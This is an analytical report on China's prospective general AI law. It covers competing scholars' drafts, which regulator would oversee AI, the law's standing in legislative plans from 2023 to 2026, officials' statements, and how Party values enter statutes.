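Zhou Hui argues for a single regulator because several agencies would otherwise supervise the same thing, a problem known in Chinese as "nine dragons governing the water". Mingli Shi uses the same image in DigiChina's collection of comments, but doubts that a new agency would be enough. China's privacy law gave the CAC a coordinating role, but enforcement remained split among the CAC, the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and others. Shi argues that the law would have to give the AI office explicit powers of its own and limit those of existing agencies.

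Version 1.0 meets only the first of these conditions. The office could investigate, make rules and impose fines, but the CAC would keep its powers under the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures. A company might then answer to two regulators for the same chatbot response. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, writes in the same collection that overlapping filings and security assessments would make compliance harder.

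Qiheng Chen suggests drawing the boundary by asking what new harms AI creates that existing laws cannot address. By that test, political content belongs with the CAC. Chinese law banned incitement to subversion long before chatbots existed, and the CAC already has the staff and procedures to police it online. By July 2026, the first phase of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed more than six million illegal items, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026). A new office would need years to build a comparable operation.

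The argument for another regulator is stronger for offline products such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, which the CAC is not an obvious choice to supervise. Han Xuzhi, who co-wrote the Scholars' Draft, points out in the essays by Yang and colleagues that existing rules cover AI services because of the CAC's remit, and that a general law should also cover such products.

The Scholars' Draft deliberately leaves open which institution would regulate AI. Cheng wants the law to allow for later reorganisation, and cites a British government paper that found general-purpose models too broad for any one regulator's remit. In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) list the lack of a clear regulator among five weaknesses in China's AI legislation. They propose joint supervision by central and local authorities, which is closer to the Scholars' Draft than to a single powerful office.

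Johanna Costigan, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, expects the Model Law to give the party-state a clearer view of AI development, even if the public does not get one. The public would see permit and filing numbers and the negative list, and would have the right to complain or ask for an explanation about listed products. But the safety assessments would go to the authorities, and the draft does not require anyone to publish them, so the public would learn little about which political topics a chatbot refuses or why.

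Neither draft names the Central Propaganda Department, so neither proposes a new power for it under its Party name. The omission is weak evidence about the department's influence, because the Interim Measures also leave out that name but give the department a role under its government name. Both drafts leave room for the same arrangement by referring to "relevant" departments.

A new office could affect the Propaganda Department more through appointments than through the law's text. The CAC's director is currently also a deputy head of the department. The Model Law does not specify who would lead the National AI Office or where it would sit. Its head might have no propaganda post, or the office might become a third name for the CAC.

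## The AI law in China's legislative plans, 2023 to 2026

By early November 2026, the government had not published an official AI bill, which would be needed to create a new AI regulator or introduce a fine of RMB 100 million. The annual legislative plans of the State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) are the best public guide to the government's intentions. The State Council named a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 plans, but not in its 2025 plan. In 2026 it promised faster legislation on AI but again listed no bill.

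### What a place in a plan is worth

The State Council's plan has two main lists of bills. The first contains bills the Council intends to send to the Standing Committee that year, with the ministries that will draft each one. The second contains "preparatory" bills, which need more work and have no named drafter. A short final group covers unnamed projects, including any that the Party's Central Committee assigns.

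The Standing Committee divides its own plan into bills already under deliberation, bills due for a first reading, and preparatory projects. It tells "relevant parties" to proceed with researching and drafting the preparatory projects, and will schedule them as circumstances allow.

The Standing Committee also issues a legislative plan every five years. According to NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the Chinese legislature, the Party's central leadership must approve this plan, but the plan does not bind the Standing Committee, which adjusts its agenda through the yearly plans.

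Even a place on the top list does not guarantee that a bill will become law. The State Council planned to submit a social assistance law in 2023, and the Standing Committee was still deliberating on it in 2026. Bills on the preparatory list are even less predictable. A national parks law on the 2023 preparatory list passed in September 2025, while a telecommunications law on the same list was on the preparatory list again in 2026.

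### From a ministry's draft to a vote

The State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the notice that carries its 2025 plan, describes the stages inside the government:

1. The drafting ministry researches the subject, collects opinions and writes a text. It must consult any department whose duties the text touches, and it needs the consent of the responsible offices for new permits, spending or changes in who does what.
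2. The Ministry of Justice reviews the text. It can send a poor draft back, and it tries to settle disputes between departments, if necessary by taking them to a higher level. For urgent bills that matter to the Party leadership, it can organise the drafting itself.
3. The State Council approves the bill and submits it to the Standing Committee, which normally considers a new law at three separate meetings and publishes the draft for comment.

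An AI law could easily stall at the first two stages because it would affect the duties of the CAC, the industry ministry, the police and several other agencies. A new AI office like the one in the Model Law would need consent from the officials who control the size and structure of the government.

The last stage, from first reading to passage, can take less than a year. The national development planning law had its first reading in April 2025 and passed in March 2026. At that pace, an AI bill introduced in early 2027 would pass around the start of 2028.

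A bill can also start in the legislature. The Standing Committee's work report of March 2026, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告*, marks the bills that NPC bodies led in drafting. One is the amendment that added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It passed in October 2025 after two readings, although the Standing Committee had originally scheduled it for 2024.

### The AI law, year by year

| Year | State Council plan | Standing Committee plan |
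|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Draft AI law on the preparatory list | Five-year plan: no AI law among 130 projects, but a general clause mentions AI's "healthy development" |
| 2024 | Draft AI law on the preparatory list | Legislation on AI's healthy development among the preparatory projects |
| 2025 | No AI law on either list; a promise to advance legislation on AI's healthy development | As in 2024 |
| 2026 | No AI law on either list; a promise to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on AI's healthy development | As in 2024 |

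The AI law's first entry is in the State Council's official annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), which lists it 25th among 34 preparatory bills, not among the 17 bills for submission. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) nevertheless reported that the Standing Committee would receive a draft that year. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) was closer to the text in describing a plan to prepare a draft.

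The Standing Committee showed less interest in an AI law from the start. Its five-year plan of September 2023 lists 79 bills that it considered fairly ready, 51 that needed more work, and a third group of broad subjects for further study, but none of these groups includes an AI law. The plan mentions AI only in a clause that lets the Standing Committee take up unlisted bills to carry out Party decisions. The Standing Committee's 2024 plan listed "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" among its preparatory projects, next to internet governance.

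The State Council kept the draft AI law on its preparatory list in 2024, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. That July, Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, explained the reasoning at a conference in Beijing. Wang argued that failing to develop would be China's greatest insecurity, and that the country could lose its competitive position if it pursued safety too far. Wang therefore recommended first interpreting existing laws flexibly, then letting local governments or the State Council make rules for particular uses, and then passing short laws or amendments where problems are urgent. Geopolitechs concluded that a general AI law was at least two to three years away, and that forecast has held up so far.

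The State Council's 2025 legislative plan no longer listed an AI law, either among the 16 bills for submission or in the long preparatory list. It had only a sentence about advancing "legislative work" for the healthy development of AI. The government published the plan with cuts, but the numbered list of bills has no gap. The change was probably a retreat from the idea of a single statute. The Standing Committee had used the same wording since 2023 and repeated it in its own 2025 plan, so the cabinet had adopted the legislature's more cautious position.

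The State Council and the Standing Committee both released their 2026 plans on 11 May. In its preface, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the State Council promises to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. It also promises better laws on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply chains, and rules for important uses of AI. Yet none of the 14 bills for submission or the 28 in preparation is an AI law. The Standing Committee's plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划*, still lists AI among the preparatory projects, this time next to online violence. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), the official summary of the two plans, does not mention AI.

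The word "comprehensive" is still a change from 2025, because it suggests a return to a single general law. Both plans allow unlisted bills for purposes such as developing "new productive forces", a Party phrase for advanced industry that would easily cover AI. The government could therefore introduce an AI bill without amending either plan.

### What officials said during 2026

Official statements became more definite over the year, though not steadily. In its March work report, the Standing Committee promised only stronger research on AI legislation. It counted five motions by NPC deputies calling for an AI law as already covered by its plans, which shows that inclusion in a plan can mean little. Justice minister He Rong also spoke of faster research that month, according to Xinhua's *Minister: China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). On 27 May, vice-minister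 of justice Wu Zeng went slightly further, promising to speed up both research and progress on a comprehensive law, as state television reported in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026).

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's economic planning agency, has been the most outspoken about the law. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the commission would speed up the legislative process for the "AI law", according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). The term "AI law" matters because the usual Chinese term for "legislation" can also cover State Council regulations, whereas a law has to go through the NPC or its Standing Committee.

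On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's innovation and high-technology department, returned to the broader term, promising faster "foundational, comprehensive" legislation to provide the main structure of China's AI rules. Separate legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin, which reported the remarks in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), added that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

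The NDRC, as reported, gave no date and named no lead drafter in either statement. The agency's prominence may mean that the law will favour industrial development, but it does not show that the NDRC is writing the bill. The NDRC's emphasis on speed is also hard to reconcile with a Standing Committee plan that schedules no first reading.

### A general law now, or later?

Zhi Zhenfeng makes the fullest case for waiting in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), a July interview with two legal scholars. Zhi works at CASS, as does the leader of the Model Law team, so the academy has no single view on timing. Zhi wants China to regulate particular fields first and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. Short, targeted rules have already dealt with problems such as the abuse of facial recognition. AI's uses are also so varied that a law covering all of them might contain little except vague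 principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local experiments would give the eventual drafters material to work from.

Zhi proposes three tests of ripeness: whether lawmakers understand how AI develops, whether they understand how industry uses it, and whether they have a firm grasp of the existing rules and how regulators apply them. The tests are sensible but set no threshold for passing. Lawmakers may never pass the first if the technology changes every few months, and an opponent of any general law could use that test to delay one indefinitely.

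Supporters of an early law see the same rapid change as a reason to legislate soon. The experts whom Global Times cited in 2023 thought a law was urgent because the industry was growing at unprecedented speed. Wang Jun, who helped write the Model Law, argued that clear duties would help business because consumers' distrust limits the industry's growth, according to Johanna Costigan in DigiChina's collection of comments. Another argument is that the present rules rank too low to create permits or large fines on their own authority.

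Dai Xin of Peking University, the other scholar in the Legal Daily interview, suggests a law that would partly answer Zhi's worry about vagueness. It would concentrate on a top-level framework with two parts. The first would direct the whole industry's attention to important social values and interests. This would be an obvious place for core socialist values, although Dai does not mention them. The second would establish who decides which questions and by what procedure, and could be quite precise even while the technology keeps changing.

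Official practice has followed Zhi's sequence so far, and the delay has little effect on the authorities' control of political content, since existing bans already apply to public chatbots. Zhi's programme for the next three to five years would also strengthen those controls. It includes moving algorithm filing, transparency management and safety assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal rank when the time is right. Someone could therefore oppose a general AI law today and still support a stronger legal basis for the system that tests chatbots' political output.

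### A quicker route for content rules

The State Council's 2026 plan includes one important text on online content, a revision of the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services. The CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security are drafting it. The measures date from 2000 and ban nine kinds of content, including material that subverts state power or harms national unity. The CAC published a proposed revision for comment in January 2021. The 2025 plan listed the revision only as a preparatory item, but the 2026 plan includes it among the 24 regulations that the State Council intends to make or revise.

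The measures are an administrative regulation despite their name, so they rank one tier above the Interim Measures on generative AI. The State Council can revise the measures without an NPC vote. The Interim Measures rely on higher-ranking texts for their bans and fines, so if the revision bans a new kind of content or raises a fine, the change could apply to chatbots without any amendment to the AI rules.

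The CAC has a good record with regulations at this stage. It was responsible for drafting two on the State Council's 2023 list, one on protecting minors online and one on network data security, which also touches on content safety. Wang and colleagues record that the first took effect in January 2024 and the second in January 2025. The revision could still be delayed, as at least six of the 30 regulations on the 2025 list reappeared on the 2026 list. But unlike the AI law, it has named drafters and a place on the active list.

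### How the Party puts values into a statute

The Party has several chances to add political language to an official bill, whatever the scholars propose. The State Council issued its 2025 plan with the Central Committee's approval, and the plan requires officials to report major legislative decisions and problems to the Central Committee. The Standing Committee has the same duty. Its 2024 plan states that the purpose is for the Party's positions to become the will of the state through legal procedures.

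Party backing can also move a bill quickly. The 2023 five-year plan placed a law on promoting ethnic unity in its second group, for bills that needed more work. The Standing Committee's 2026 report calls the law a major political task that the Party's central leadership had assigned. The bill had its first reading in September 2025 and passed in March 2026. If the leadership wanted an AI law as much, that law's current preparatory status would be little obstacle.

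In May 2018 the Central Committee issued a separate plan for writing core socialist values into legislation. It aimed to build them fully into the legal system within five to ten years, or by 2028 at the latest, when the current NPC's term ends. In March 2023 the NPC added the principle to the Legislation Law, which governs how China makes laws. Article 8 now states that legislation should advocate and promote core socialist values.

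An AI law is therefore very likely to express the values in some form, but neither text requires every statute to contain the phrase. The Civil Code of 2020 names the values in its first article, but the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both passed in 2021, do not, even though the Party's plan was already three years old. An official AI law could follow the Scholars' Draft in leaving out the phrase and still satisfy the Party. The Legislation Law's newer article and the habit of naming the values in AI rules make that somewhat less likely than it was in 2021.

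The Central Propaganda Department can take part in drafting legislation under its government name. The State Council's 2025 plan assigned it, under that name, to draft regulations on public reading. The same plan requires drafters to consult any body whose duties a bill affects, so they would have to consult the department on an AI bill with clauses on news or publishing.

### What became of an earlier scholars' draft

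The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, kept little of the 2005 CASS draft, which suggests that the scholars' drafts of the AI law may not be reliable previews of the final text. In the introduction to DigiChina's collection, Graham Webster explains that the official effort stalled for years after the CASS team, which included Zhou Hanhua, produced its draft. When work resumed in the late 2010s, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the old draft was no longer suitable.

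Mingli Shi recalls in the same collection that Zhou Hanhua had also argued for a new personal data agency, but the coordinating role went to the CAC. The CAC could likewise be chosen over the National AI Office that the Model Law proposes.

The comparison has limits. Webster notes that scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into official bills, and the AI teams have kept their work more current than the 2005 team could. The Model Law reached its third version in 2025, and the Zhejiang draft came out weeks before the NDRC's November statement. But the 2005 team had the advantage of working at a government office's request, and no such request is evident for the Scholars' Draft or the Zhejiang draft.
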